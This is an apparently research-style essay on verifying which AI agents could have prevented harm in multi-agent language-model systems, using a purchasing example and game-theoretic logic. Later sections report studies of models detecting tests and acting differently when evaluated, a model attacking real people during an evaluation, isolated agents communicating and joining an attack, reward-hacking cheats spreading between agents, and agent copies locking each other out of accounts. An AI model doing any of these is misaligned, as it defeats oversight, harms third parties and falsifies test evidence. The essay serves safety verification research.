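TriCEGAR builds on *AgentGuard* (2025), which learns a similar model while the agent runs but needs developers to write the rules that turn log entries into states. TriCEGAR learns those rules as a decision tree. Each branch asks a yes-or-no question about the logged data, and the program picks the question whose answer best predicts the agent's next tool. For example, if C cancels in half of the logged situations and holds in the other half, its next tool has one bit of uncertainty. If C cancels exactly when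 two orders are open, the question "Are two orders open?" removes all of that uncertainty, so the program uses it to split the log.

This criterion separates situations in which the agent behaves differently, but its actions can have different effects even where it behaves the same. Suppose again that the supplier accepts cancellations by day and ignores them at night. If C cancels equally often at both times, the tree does not split on time. It puts day and night in one state, where the probability that cancelling works depends on the share of logged runs that took place by day.

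TriCEGAR also treats any transition missing from the logs as impossible. If the logs cover only daytime runs, cancelling works every time in the model, so C appears to have a power that it lacks at night.

The planned refinement step has a related weakness. In ordinary counterexample-guided refinement, a counterexample is spurious if the real system cannot produce it. Koohestani and colleagues instead call a counterexample spurious if no logged run supports it, so a void that could happen but has not happened yet would count as spurious. They acknowledge that this offers no guarantee about unobserved runs, and their prototype does not yet include the refinement step.

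Logs are still useful for verifying responsibility, because one logged direct payment is enough to keep that action on A's may list. But an action's absence from the logs doesn't justify removing it from the list, so a model that contains only what A and B have done can overstate C's power to determine the outcome.

### Letting the language model do anything the harness permits

Instead of predicting the language model's choices, an engineer can leave them completely open. Verification researchers call such a component an oracle: the model of the system says which answers the component may return but not how it picks one. The harness is ordinary software, so the engineer can work from its code:

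1. List the harness's states, such as "waiting for a request" and "waiting for approval".
2. For each state, list every action that the harness would accept from the language model.
3. For each of these actions, work out what the harness and the tools would do next.
4. Let the language model return any accepted action in every state, and check all the runs that result.

Suppose A's harness passes every order above €1,000 to a manager and forwards it to the supplier only after the manager approves. A model checker can establish that A places no such order without approval, whatever the language model writes. This still holds if a supplier manipulates A by email, or if the company installs a different language model. The engineer doesn't need logs, prompts, or assumptions about memory or random seeds.

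*Containment Verification* develops this idea into a machine-checked proof. It lets the AI return any action of the types that the surrounding software accepts, and requires that software to enforce a safety policy in every case. The paper demonstrates this on PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework for language-model agents, with proofs written in the verification language Dafny. The guarantee covers only policies that the software can enforce at its boundary and that can be expressed using the events, action arguments and states in the model. For example, if A emails the supplier and the model doesn't include the supplier's response to email, the proof does not cover the order that follows.

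The proof uses forward simulation, which matches each run of the real software to a run of its specification. Like other over-approximations, it therefore shows that no run breaks the policy, but it does not show that any agent has a strategy.

### When the harness model gets the timing wrong

An oracle model is sound only if the engineer has described the harness correctly, including its timing, which is easy to get wrong. In a concurrent game structure, an agent sees the current state and acts in a single step, but a language-model agent reads some data, spends seconds or minutes generating an answer, and only then acts. Khan models these phases separately in the specification language TLA+ and shows what can go wrong between them. For example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins to write a flight booking. If the user changes the date to 21 June while the agent is writing,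 the agent still books the flight for the 14th.

Khan calls this a stale generation. In tests with GPT-4o, it occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three kinds of task. Khan designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to produce extreme results, so those two rates are not estimates of how common the problem is.

Such delays can change who was able to prevent a harm. In the purchasing system without a cancel action, A, B and C act in turn and each sees the earlier choices. Two of its four harmful outcomes are voids. Suppose C starts generating its answer before B's decision reaches the shared record, so that B and C in effect choose at the same time. If A orders, B holds and C orders, C is responsible in a model that assumes strict turns, because C could have held after seeing the other two choices. In the real system, C had to choose while B might still order, so holding would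 not have guaranteed that the harm was prevented, and this outcome is a third void.

An engineer can avoid this error by modeling "read" and "act" as separate steps for each agent and letting other agents act in between. This makes the model larger, but it no longer treats C as having information that had not yet arrived.

### What an oracle cannot show

An oracle satisfies the rule for voids when it stands in for A and B, the agents that might interfere, because it includes every action they might take. For C, it allows far too many actions. In the purchasing game, an oracle in C's place can always return "cancel", so the check finds no void. But the real C may never produce a valid cancel command, for example because it always gets the order number wrong.

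This is the permission reading of "could have", and it has the same weakness of showing what C's position allows but not what C can do. Refining the harness model cannot fix this, because the missing information is about the language model.

### A proposal for combining the three kinds of evidence

The three methods miss different things, so an engineer can use each for the part of the model that it supports. The procedure proposed below combines the work above with the rule for voids, but none of the papers tests it.

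1. **Take the may lists from the harness.** For each agent, include every action that the harness accepts, every effect those actions might have, and any delay between reading and acting.
2. **Use logs to look for mistakes in the harness model.** Replay every logged run in it, including the strangest ones. If the model cannot follow a run, it is missing an action or an effect, and the engineer has to add it. Frequent and rare behaviour count equally here, so the engineer should not filter the logs.
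3. **Take the must lists from direct tests.** Apply the earlier rule for must lists in every model state where C's strategy needs an action. Use realistic conversation histories, and check both C's answer and what the tool then does.
4. **Run the void check with these lists.**
5. **Record the evidence behind each list.** A proof about the harness and a success rate from tests do not support a verdict equally well.

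The formula for the number of logged runs also gives the number of tests needed for the must lists. Suppose the model has 20 states in which C might have to cancel, and the engineer wants 95% confidence of catching every state where C fails at least 1% of the time. That takes 100 × ln(20/0.05), or about 600 tests per state and 12,000 in all.

If C passes every test, cancelling goes on its must list in all 20 states. The verdict is then that the system is void-free provided that C can cancel, and C fails to cancel in less than 1% of situations like those tested. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the earlier argument about must and may actions, which assumed that a must action always works.

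Suppose instead that C passes in 18 states but fails 30 times out of 600 in each of the two states with long email threads. In those two states, cancelling moves to C's may list. If A and B can overspend through either state, and no other agent can prevent it, the verdict is undefined. The engineer could shorten the threads before C reads them, which might be enough for C to pass. The company could also have the harness cancel automatically whenever two orders are open. Overspending would then be impossible, so there would be no harm to be responsible for.

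Logs are more useful for confirming a void, where the two lists swap roles. If A pays directly in a log, the engineer can try to reproduce the payment across the whole model state and, if that works reliably, add the payment to A's must list.

Step 1 is likely to be the hardest in practice. If a harness lets an agent run any command on a computer, the may list covers almost every possible effect. Nobody can then guarantee anything in the model, and no prevention claim is true in it. An engineer who wants a useful verdict will often have to restrict the harness before modelling it.

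### How far strategic logics have reached language-model agents

Research on language-model agents has so far concentrated on other questions. For *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) searched six databases in May 2026 and reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. They define a safety property as a formula in one of three temporal logics: linear temporal logic, computation tree logic (which adds "on every run" and "on some run"), or a probabilistic version of computation tree logic.

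None of these can directly express that C has a strategy that works whatever A and B do. Computation tree logic can express that some run stays within budget, but that run may require everyone's cooperation. In the purchasing system without a cancel action, when A, B and C all choose at once, such a run exists because all three could hold, yet every harmful outcome is a void. The probabilistic logic has the same limit when a model like TriCEGAR's leaves several agents' choices open. The calculation treats those choices as if one decision-maker controlled them all, so the lowest probability of overspending is 0.

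In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) describe model checking of agents' strategic abilities as well established for classical multi-agent systems. To their knowledge, nobody had applied it to language-model agents to check whether negotiations follow a protocol. They chose to check each message before it reaches the other agent rather than do full model checking, because per-message checking is practical in a live system.

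One of their experiments shows the risk of filling the gap with assumptions about rational behaviour. Two language models bid in auctions where the optimal bid is exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. One model bid that amount in all 30 trials, the other in only one. An engineer who modelled A and B as rational players would have left out most of what the second model did. May lists avoid this risk because they do not depend on what an agent ought to want.

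Khan's work covers several language-model agents at once, but its properties concern the order of reads and writes, not what any agent could guarantee. Some work that combines the two fields uses a language model to help with verification rather than as the system being verified. Aruta and colleagues, for example, use one to propose strategies that a model checker then verifies.

These studies do not establish that nobody has verified the strategic abilities of a language-model agent. Albayaydh and Zhao's remark concerns only negotiation protocols, and none of the eight main search phrases that Dantas and colleagues used mentions strategies or coalitions. The existing logic is probably sufficient, since tools such as MCMAS could already check a game as small as the purchasing example. But none of these studies supplies the input such a tool would need for a working language-model agent: a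 list of what each agent might do and a list of what it can be relied on to do.

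## How can the model represent what a learned agent knows?

Must and may lists record what an agent can do, but to prevent harm the agent must also know when to do it. Game models represent this knowledge with an indistinguishability relation, which lists the pairs of states that each agent cannot tell apart. In the earlier example, the supplier has one cancellation form for the day and another for the night, and C has no clock, so C's relation pairs the day state with the night state.

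Jamroga and colleagues require indistinguishability between states to be an equivalence relation, so if C confuses state 1 with state 2, and state 2 with state 3, it must also confuse state 1 with state 3. C must have the same available actions in states it confuses, since otherwise its options would reveal which state it was in. A uniform strategy chooses the same action in all such states, so C has to use the same form day and night.

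### The poisoned king

The poisoned king example in Yazdanpanah and colleagues shows how knowledge affects groups. N and E, the leaders with 1 and 3 grams of poison, act first, and neither sees the other's choice. W and S, who have 3 and 5 grams of antidote, act next without knowing what is in the cup. All four know who carries what and that a surplus of 4 grams of either substance is fatal.

| Poison already in the cup | W and S both hold back | Only W drops | Only S drops | Both drop |
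|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | lives | lives | dies | dies |
| 1 gram (from N) | lives | lives | dies | dies |
| 3 grams (from E) | lives | lives | lives | dies |
| 4 grams (from both) | dies | lives | lives | dies |

"Only W drops" is the one column without a death. W and S can follow that plan whichever row they are in, so they have a uniform strategy and are responsible as a group.

N and W also have a plan, which is for both to hold back. If E drops the poison, the cup holds 3 grams and the king survives whatever S does. If E holds back, S's 5 grams can kill him. Yazdanpanah and colleagues conclude that N and W are not responsible, because their plan depends on knowing what E did.

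Ignorance is only part of the reason N and W cannot guarantee the king's survival. If E holds back and S drops, the king dies whatever N and W do, so they could not guarantee his survival even if W could see into the cup. W's position alone shows the effect of ignorance more clearly. When the cup holds exactly 3 grams of poison, W can save the king by holding back. But W cannot see into the cup, and in the first two rows S can still kill the king if W holds back.

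Whether W counts as "able" in that state depends on which starting states the definition covers. "Always hold back" is a uniform strategy, and it succeeds from the row that W is actually in. Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition covers only runs from the actual state, so read literally, it makes W responsible for missing a choice that W could have got right only by luck. In the ThreeBallot paper, Belardinelli and colleagues call this kind of ability objective. Subjective ability requires the strategy to succeed from every state that the agents consider possible.

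*Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) separates three requirements: that a uniform strategy succeeds, that the agents know some strategy succeeds, and that they know which strategy succeeds. Naumov and Tao's straw-drawing game falls between the case of W and the case of W and S together.

| Case | A uniform strategy succeeds | They know that one exists | They know which one |
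|---|---|---|---|
| W, with 3 grams of poison in the cup | yes | no | no |
| Bob, after Alice has hidden the straws | yes | yes | no |
| W and S together | yes | yes | yes |

A void check should demand the last column, or it will credit Bob with a power he has only by guessing.

### Which mistakes about knowledge are safe

Engineers will rarely get the relation exactly right, so it matters which way they err. One relation is coarser than another if it makes all the same pairs of states indistinguishable, plus some others. Any strategy that is uniform under the coarser relation is also uniform under the finer one. For example, an agent with a clock can follow a plan that ignores the time. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2018) uses this fact as an immediate step in a proof. Making C's information coarser can therefore remove uniform strategies but never add any. On the subjective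 reading, it also adds states from which C's plan has to succeed, which makes prevention even harder.

This suggests another rule for a void-free verdict, alongside the one about must actions: *the engineer should credit an agent with prevention only under the least information it might have*. The verdict then still holds if C turns out to have a clock. If coarsening joins states in which C's must lists differ, the engineer has to restrict C's plan to actions that are on all of those lists.

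C's guarantee does not depend on what A and B know, because it must hold against every combination of their actions, including those they could find only by luck. This requirement is not too strict, because the same 2018 proof shows that, along any single run, an agent with partial information and a memory of the run can make the same moves as a fully informed agent.

Confirming a void requires the opposite assumption, that each agent has the most information it might have, because every agent must fail even then. The engineer therefore needs two relations for each agent, as well as two lists of actions.

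This simple rule fails for minimal groups. Suppose N and E both hold back, and W and S then both drop their antidote into the clean wine. If S could see the cup, S could have saved the king alone by holding back, so the pair of W and S is not minimal and only S is responsible. If S could not see the cup, it might have held 4 grams of poison, and holding back would not have guaranteed the king's survival. S alone is then not responsible, but the pair is. Because taking information away from S can make a new group responsible, neither a coarse nor a fine relation is safe by itself for deciding which groups are responsible. To be sure that a group is minimal, the engineer has to show that it succeeds with the least information and that every smaller group inside it fails with the most.

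### What reaches a language model

None of these logics was written for language models, so the estimation method below is an inference. It starts with the most information the agent could have, which the engineer can work out from the harness. At each step, a language model's input text contains its instructions, the conversation so far, tool results, retrieved documents, stored memories and messages from other agents. If two states produce exactly the same text, the model cannot distinguish them.

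A language-model agent's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, limits how much of the run it can remember. The engineer can include the window's contents in the game model's state. Belardinelli and colleagues do the equivalent for voters, whose strategies need no separate memory because the states and the relation already encode what each agent has observed. For a language-model agent, this would also avoid the undecidable case of agents that remember everything.

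Information that C could look up is different from information that C has. If C has a clock tool, day and night look the same to C until it calls the tool, so the model should represent checking the time as an action that leads to two distinguishable states. Other agents can also affect what C sees. When A reports that it is holding, C's input is the same whether or not the report is true. If the harness drops old text to make room for new, a long message from A could push B's order out of C's view. Any estimate of the least information C might have must allow for this and for messages that nobody planned.

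### Information that is present but unused

An agent can have a fact in its context and still act as if it did not. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured how often this happens. In each sequence of tasks, a user established a fact, such as an agreed refund, sometimes revised it in a later session, and then asked the agent for an action that depended on it. In 55 cases, a retrieval system gave GPT-4.1-mini the correct, revised value, but the agent ignored it in 25 of them.

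Part of the explanation may be that the retrieval system returned old and new values together without showing which was newer. In game terms, the agent could not distinguish a refund changed from 30 to 20 from one changed from 20 to 30, even though it could see both numbers. Agents that received the full transcripts, where the order was visible, succeeded in 95% to 100% of tasks with a revised fact. But on tasks that required several facts at once, these agents also failed to use the facts they had in up to half of cases. The automatic measure missed some uses where the agent had reformatted a value, so the true failure rates are probably a little lower. Most of the agents were small or older models, although a spot check with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern.

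*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) followed individual memories through 8,000 runs of a coding agent. For each memory, a language-model judge compared the delivered text with what the agent could already see, then looked for the memory's influence on later actions. Depending on the system, 51% to 80% of the relevant memories went unused. The agent may still have been able to use them, because most deliveries in two of the three memory systems repeated something still visible, and a coding agent may reasonably ignore a relevant hint.

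Long contexts make this problem worse. *LOCA-bench* (2026) documents agents that retrieve the right value and later write it down incorrectly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was placed in a longer history, although the context still contained the relevant information. The agents failed mainly because they lost track of their objective and repeated themselves.

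To estimate the least information C might have, an engineer therefore needs to test whether C can act on a difference. For the two cancellation forms, the test could work like this:

1. Take realistic email threads and make two copies of each that differ only in the timestamp.
2. Tell C to use the day form before 18:00 and the night form afterwards.
3. Treat day and night as distinguishable only if C reliably picks the right form in both copies.

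The test needs both the day and night copies, because an agent that always uses the day form gets every daytime copy right. Without the instruction, C might use the same form day and night only because nobody had told it that the time was important. If C fails the test, the engineer merges the two states, which is the safe choice.

The results may not form an equivalence relation, which the definition requires. For example, C might reliably distinguish an order of €1,000 from one of €1,200, but neither from one of €1,100. The engineer then has to merge all three amounts. Merging makes C's information coarser in the model than it really is, so it cannot produce a false void-free verdict.

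### Looking for knowledge inside the network

Researchers with access to the network's internal activity can look for a distinction there directly. A linear probe is a simple formula that scores this activity for signs of a fact. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for whether a prompt came from a test or from a real user, and applied them to six open-weight models. The probe at each model's best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning it ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

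The models' outputs hardly reflected this. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it took the prompt for a test, and the correlation between the probe's score and such signs stayed below 0.19. When the team strengthened the signal inside four of the models, those models mentioned testing more often, so the signal can influence output even though it usually doesn't predict it.

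Probes can also measure something other than what they were built to measure. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote real users' prompts in the format of a benchmark, and a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training the probe on matched pairs that separated format from purpose cut this error to 7.2%. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), the wording used to build the probe determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of tests than smaller ones.

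A successful probe shows that a distinction exists somewhere in the network, which is a reason to include it in the finer relation. This does not justify crediting C with a plan that depends on the distinction. A failed probe is weak evidence that the distinction is absent, since the network may store the information in a form that a linear formula misses. Probes are probably most useful for finding distinctions that the engineer did not think to include in the model.

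### When the agent can tell a test from real work

One important distinction is between tests and real work. An engineer who tests C on 600 invented email threads and then relies on the results for live orders has put both in the same model state, but C may be able to tell them apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's closed family did best. Because the benchmark prompts models to make the distinction, it measures whether they can make it, not how often they do so unprompted.

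*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because it might suspect a test during real work too. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%.

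For a model of behaviour, it matters most whether suspecting a test changes what the agent does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2, in which readings of the network's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of the effect's size or direction. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports more direct evidence that suppressing awareness of tests made models do more covert harm and adding it made them do less.

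C keeps all its strategies if it can recognise tests, and the extra information can only give it more. For example, "Cancel whenever two orders are open" remains uniform because it prescribes the same action in tests and in live use. But recognising tests weakens the evidence that C can carry the strategy out. Suppose that C recognises 80% of the tests and always cancels in them when told to, but ignores the instruction in 5% of the situations it takes for real. It will fail about 6 of 600 tests, or 1%, but if it takes all live work for real, it will fail 5% of the time there. If C recognised every test, it would never fail one, however many the engineer ran.

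A Markov chain fitted to test runs has the same defect, and checking the chain against more test runs will not reveal it. If the engineer splits the state into "test" and "live", all the data describes the test state. Cancelling then belongs on C's must list for tests but only on its may list for live orders, and a verdict that depends on C cancelling a live order becomes undefined. May lists taken from the harness are unaffected, because they already allow A to do things in live use that it never did in a test.

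Agents also make the opposite mistake, taking real situations for tests. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. An engineer who only questioned the agent would have recorded that it could use the distinction between real and simulated targets, so the test with paired threads scores actions rather than answers.

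Drills in the live system would give better evidence about C. The company could occasionally place a real order that it doesn't need and tell C to cancel it, with nothing in C's input to mark the order as a drill. This is practical for small orders, but the company is unlikely to stage a ruinously large one, so it would still have the least evidence about how C behaves when prevention matters most.

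## What happens to the model when agents coordinate without being designed to?

The purchasing model lists what agents A, B and C can each do and see, but not how they might coordinate. Emergent coordination is joint behaviour that the designers did not specify. An engineer who studies each agent alone may fail to predict which outcomes the agents can reach together, or how often they will reach them.

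### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the ten guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents can't exchange messages and don't know each other's guesses or the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was "too high" or "too low".

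Agents that all reason alike can get stuck. Suppose ten agents must each guess a number so that their guesses add up to 137. If all ten guess 13, the total is 130. If all ten then move to 14, the total is 140, and they can alternate between the two forever. They would win if seven guessed 14 and three guessed 13, but nobody can tell them which seven should move.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules and advice to keep halving the range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the agents had personas and instructions to consider what the others might guess and complement it. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

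To look for coordination beneath the success rates, Riedl measured synergy, which is information that the members of a group carry jointly but not individually. One test asks how well the group's current error (its total minus the target) predicts its next error, and whether the members' separate guesses can account for that. With V for the group's error, X₁ to X₁₀ for the ten guesses, and I for mutual information (the number of bits one quantity reveals about another), the score is:

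I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

A positive score indicates synergy. Across all groups in each condition, scores were higher than in shuffled versions of the same data. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes entirely from pooling the groups.

Another measure, how much information three agents' guesses together give about the group's next error, was near zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third. Agents with personas also developed steadier individual habits, such as always guessing low, and the extra instruction strengthened this effect. The clearest signs of coordination therefore came from the groups prompted to coordinate.

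### Is synergy the same as coordination?

Synergy can arise without any coordination. If two fair coins are tossed separately, knowing one result doesn't help predict whether they match, but knowing both settles it. All the information about whether they match is therefore synergistic, although neither coin influenced the other. Riedl's agents also react to the same feedback, which could link their guesses even if none of them adapts to the others.

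Riedl tested this explanation with simulated agents that mechanically halve the range, and subtracted the behaviour they would produce. The pooled whole-group score stayed positive. A test on pairs of agents was less stable. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two, only the third condition passed after this subtraction. With a simpler correction for trends over time, the first two conditions passed and the third failed, which Riedl attributes to sparse data. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) acknowledges that such results depend on the chosen parts, target, timescale and measure, and distinguishes detecting synergy from identifying its cause.

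The reverse error matters more for responsibility. Suppose A, B and C all order in one round, all hold in the next, and keep alternating. The group's current behaviour predicts its next move perfectly, which is worth 1 bit. Each agent's current behaviour also predicts the group's next move perfectly, so the three agents' bits are subtracted and the score is 1 − 3 = −2 bits, even though agents that all order together seriously threaten the budget. A low synergy score therefore doesn't rule out dangerous coordination, and a high one is at most a reason to investigate.

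### Shared notes and copied cheats

An engineer gets firmer evidence by changing one thing and seeing whether the joint behaviour changes. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave each of four agents an arithmetic task and a place to store notes. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, one of these two agents could work out 34, the other 39, and both had to report the product, 1,326. No prompt mentioned other agents, but all four kept their notes in the same place.

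GPT-6 Astra agents with a shared store solved the joint problem in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. With the same prompts but truly private stores, they never solved it in either version, so the shared store was the channel that made success possible.

Small details determined whether agents used the workspace. Without an instruction to check it again before submitting, Astra agents read each other's notes in 1 of 50 runs instead of all 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents never read each other's notes even with the instruction, largely because they hardly ever wrote any. Some apparent coordination was accidental. In one version, GPT-5 nano agents picked up each other's values in 17 of 50 runs, but in 15 of these they were only rereading their own entries, which another agent had since overwritten.

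Unplanned communication also happens on a much larger scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

Agents can also influence each other without pursuing a common aim. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating spreads. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code that targeted the test and to report any task they could not complete. In the team experiments, they could open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission.

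Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label works as permission, and that the code shows agents a method that passes.

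In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The result depended on the problem and the model. On a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these experiments are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. But cheating can also start without a planted cheat. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, and Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

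None of these experiments measured responsibility. Their consequences for a game model, set out below, follow from combining them with the definitions of ability.

### A pact between opponents adds nothing to the list

If A and B coordinate using only actions in the model, C can still cancel. This guarantee also holds if cheating spreads, provided that cheating is already on every agent's may list. If the guarantee allows for an action every time, it holds whether an agent takes that action 7% or 94% of the time.

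This holds in longer games too, as long as the check lets A and B take any sequence of their listed actions. Some checks restrict every agent to strategies without memory, which makes it too easy for C to get credit for prevention. Suppose the harm requires A to hold in the first round and order in the second, and both rounds look the same to A. Without memory, A has to do the same thing in both rounds, but a note from B in a shared store could tell A which round it is. The memory limit should therefore apply only to the agent that gets credit for prevention.

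### Missing actions, channels and joint effects

The guarantee fails when the game model omits something agents can do together or to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of an AI model working on the same server, each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. In many runs, one copy ended the dispute by locking the others out of their accounts. The copies were in conflict rather than cooperating, but an engineer could easily omit this kind of action from a game model. If A can revoke C's access, A can remove C's cancel action before C needs it.

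A channel can weaken a guarantee by changing what the preventing agent sees. In one of Abrahamsson and colleagues' runs, two agents saved different answers under the same name in a shared store, and one of them read back the other's number. It noticed the mistake and submitted its own answer. If C kept its count of open orders in such a store, A could accidentally overwrite the count, and C might not notice.

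Joint effects are the hardest to find by testing agents separately. Suppose A and B can each email the supplier. One email does nothing, but the supplier treats two matching emails as a confirmed purchase, which overspends the budget and which C cannot cancel. A and B now have three actions each, so there are 27 joint choices, nine of which overspend.

All nine are voids, as all ten were when A could pay the supplier directly. C can no longer rely on cancelling, and neither A nor B can stop the other two agents from both ordering. An engineer who tested A's and B's email tools separately would find nothing wrong with either.

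### Groups that have a plan but cannot settle on it

The model may assume coordination that a group of agents doesn't have. A coalition counts as able to prevent harm if a joint plan for doing so exists. Hawke argues in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* that this criterion assumes reliable communication among the coalition's members. In Hawke's example, two generals can defeat an enemy only by attacking at the same moment. Many moments would work, but the generals cannot agree on one without a way to communicate.

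The purchasing agents can face the same difficulty. Suppose only A and B remain and the company needs exactly one order, because placing two would overspend and placing none would leave the shelves empty. Two plans work, since either agent can order while the other holds. The usual definition therefore makes the pair responsible if anything goes wrong. But if they choose at the same time and cannot communicate, neither knows whether to order or hold.

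Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance propose a stricter definition in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*. Each agent discards any strategy that it believes is worse than another, given the strategies the others might still use. The agents repeat this until nothing is left to discard. The group is jointly able only if every combination of the remaining strategies succeeds. Here, A and B both keep ordering and holding, because each action is right in one case. Two of the four combinations fail, so the pair is not jointly able.

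Some groups are still responsible under the stricter definition. In the three-agent system without the cancel action, where only overspending is harmful, A and B can guarantee safety only by both holding. Ordering never helps them guarantee safety, so each discards it, and the pair meets the definition.

Copies of one model may do worse than agents that choose at random. If A and B each toss a coin to decide whether to order, they place exactly one order half the time. Two copies with identical inputs and no randomness always make the same choice, so they never place exactly one order. Anthropic observed a less extreme case, in which 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave their branch of the code the same name.

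Letting agents talk doesn't solve the problem either. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to pool their facts to find the better of two options. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%.

A void-free verdict is safe from this error because it credits only single agents. The error affects claims about which group was responsible. It could also mislead an engineer who models A and B as one agent after watching them act together, because agents that coordinate in causing harm may be unable to coordinate to prevent it. In Vaid's experiments, 82% of agents still cheated after a teammate's warning if the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the record carried no label. An engineer should therefore credit a group with a joint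 plan only if its members reliably settle on that plan in tests, using the channels they will really have.

### When separate failure rates mislead

Coordination also changes how often harm happens. Suppose C has no cancel action, and each of the three agents wrongly orders with probability 0.1. If they err independently, the probability that at least two order is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. If they always act alike, it is 10%. Each agent's error rate is the same either way, so testing agents individually cannot distinguish the two cases.

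| Event | Independent errors | Agents always act alike | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one orders | 27.1% | 10% | 30% |
| At least two order | 2.8% | 10% | 15% |
| All three order | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |

The system can overspend more often when agents order in pairs than when all three act alike. If each of the three pairs orders together 5% of the time while the third agent holds, every agent still orders 10% of the time, but the system overspends 15% of the time. This is the maximum, because the agents place 0.3 orders per round on average and each overspend requires at least two. The first row shows that assuming independence can also overstate harm when one mistake is enough to cause it.

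Vaid's figures suggest how large the error could be. An engineer who tested agents alone would measure a 7% cheating rate and, assuming the agents act independently, predict that two agents both cheat in about 0.5% of cases. If the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheat, its cheating rate is 94%, and the estimate rises to 0.07 × 0.94, or about 6.6%, about 13 times as high. The 7% and 94% rates come from different set-ups, so the comparison is only rough.

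The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Suppose the company adds D, a second agent that can cancel, and C and D each miss 5% of the cases that need cancelling. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of those cases get past both agents. If D is a copy of C and misses exactly the same cases, 5% still get past both, so adding D doesn't help. Peer *k*-oversight would improve from one to two either way, because it counts how many agents have the power to prevent harm. Using a different model for D may help, but the engineer would have to test both agents on the same cases to find out.

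### Adding possible channels to the model

An engineer can treat channels that nobody has seen the agents use as may actions, which are actions an agent might have. The engineer first lists every place where one agent can write and another can read, including logs, caches, stored memories, shared files and public listings. For each place, the engineer adds a may action for anything the software would let an agent write there, and models how it could change what the readers see. A test in which agents ignore a channel isn't a reason to remove it, since one sentence in the prompt made the difference between 1 and 50 runs for the Astra agents.

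Some of these additions have greater drawbacks than others. The table starts from the purchasing system in which C certainly has a cancel action, and adds one possibility at a time. In every row, A and B act before C, and C normally sees their orders.

| What might be possible | C's plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B exchange private messages | cancel if both ordered | void-free |
| A changes B's entry in the order record | always cancel | void-free |
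| A changes B's entry in the order record | cancel if both ordered | undefined |
| A and B send the two matching emails | any | undefined |
| A revokes C's access | any | undefined |

Messages between A and B do not weaken C's guarantee, because it already allows for everything the two agents might do. Changes to the order record remove C's useful plan and leave only the impractical one of cancelling everything. In the last two rows, C has no plan that certainly works. Adding every conceivable channel would therefore leave the verdict undefined for many systems.

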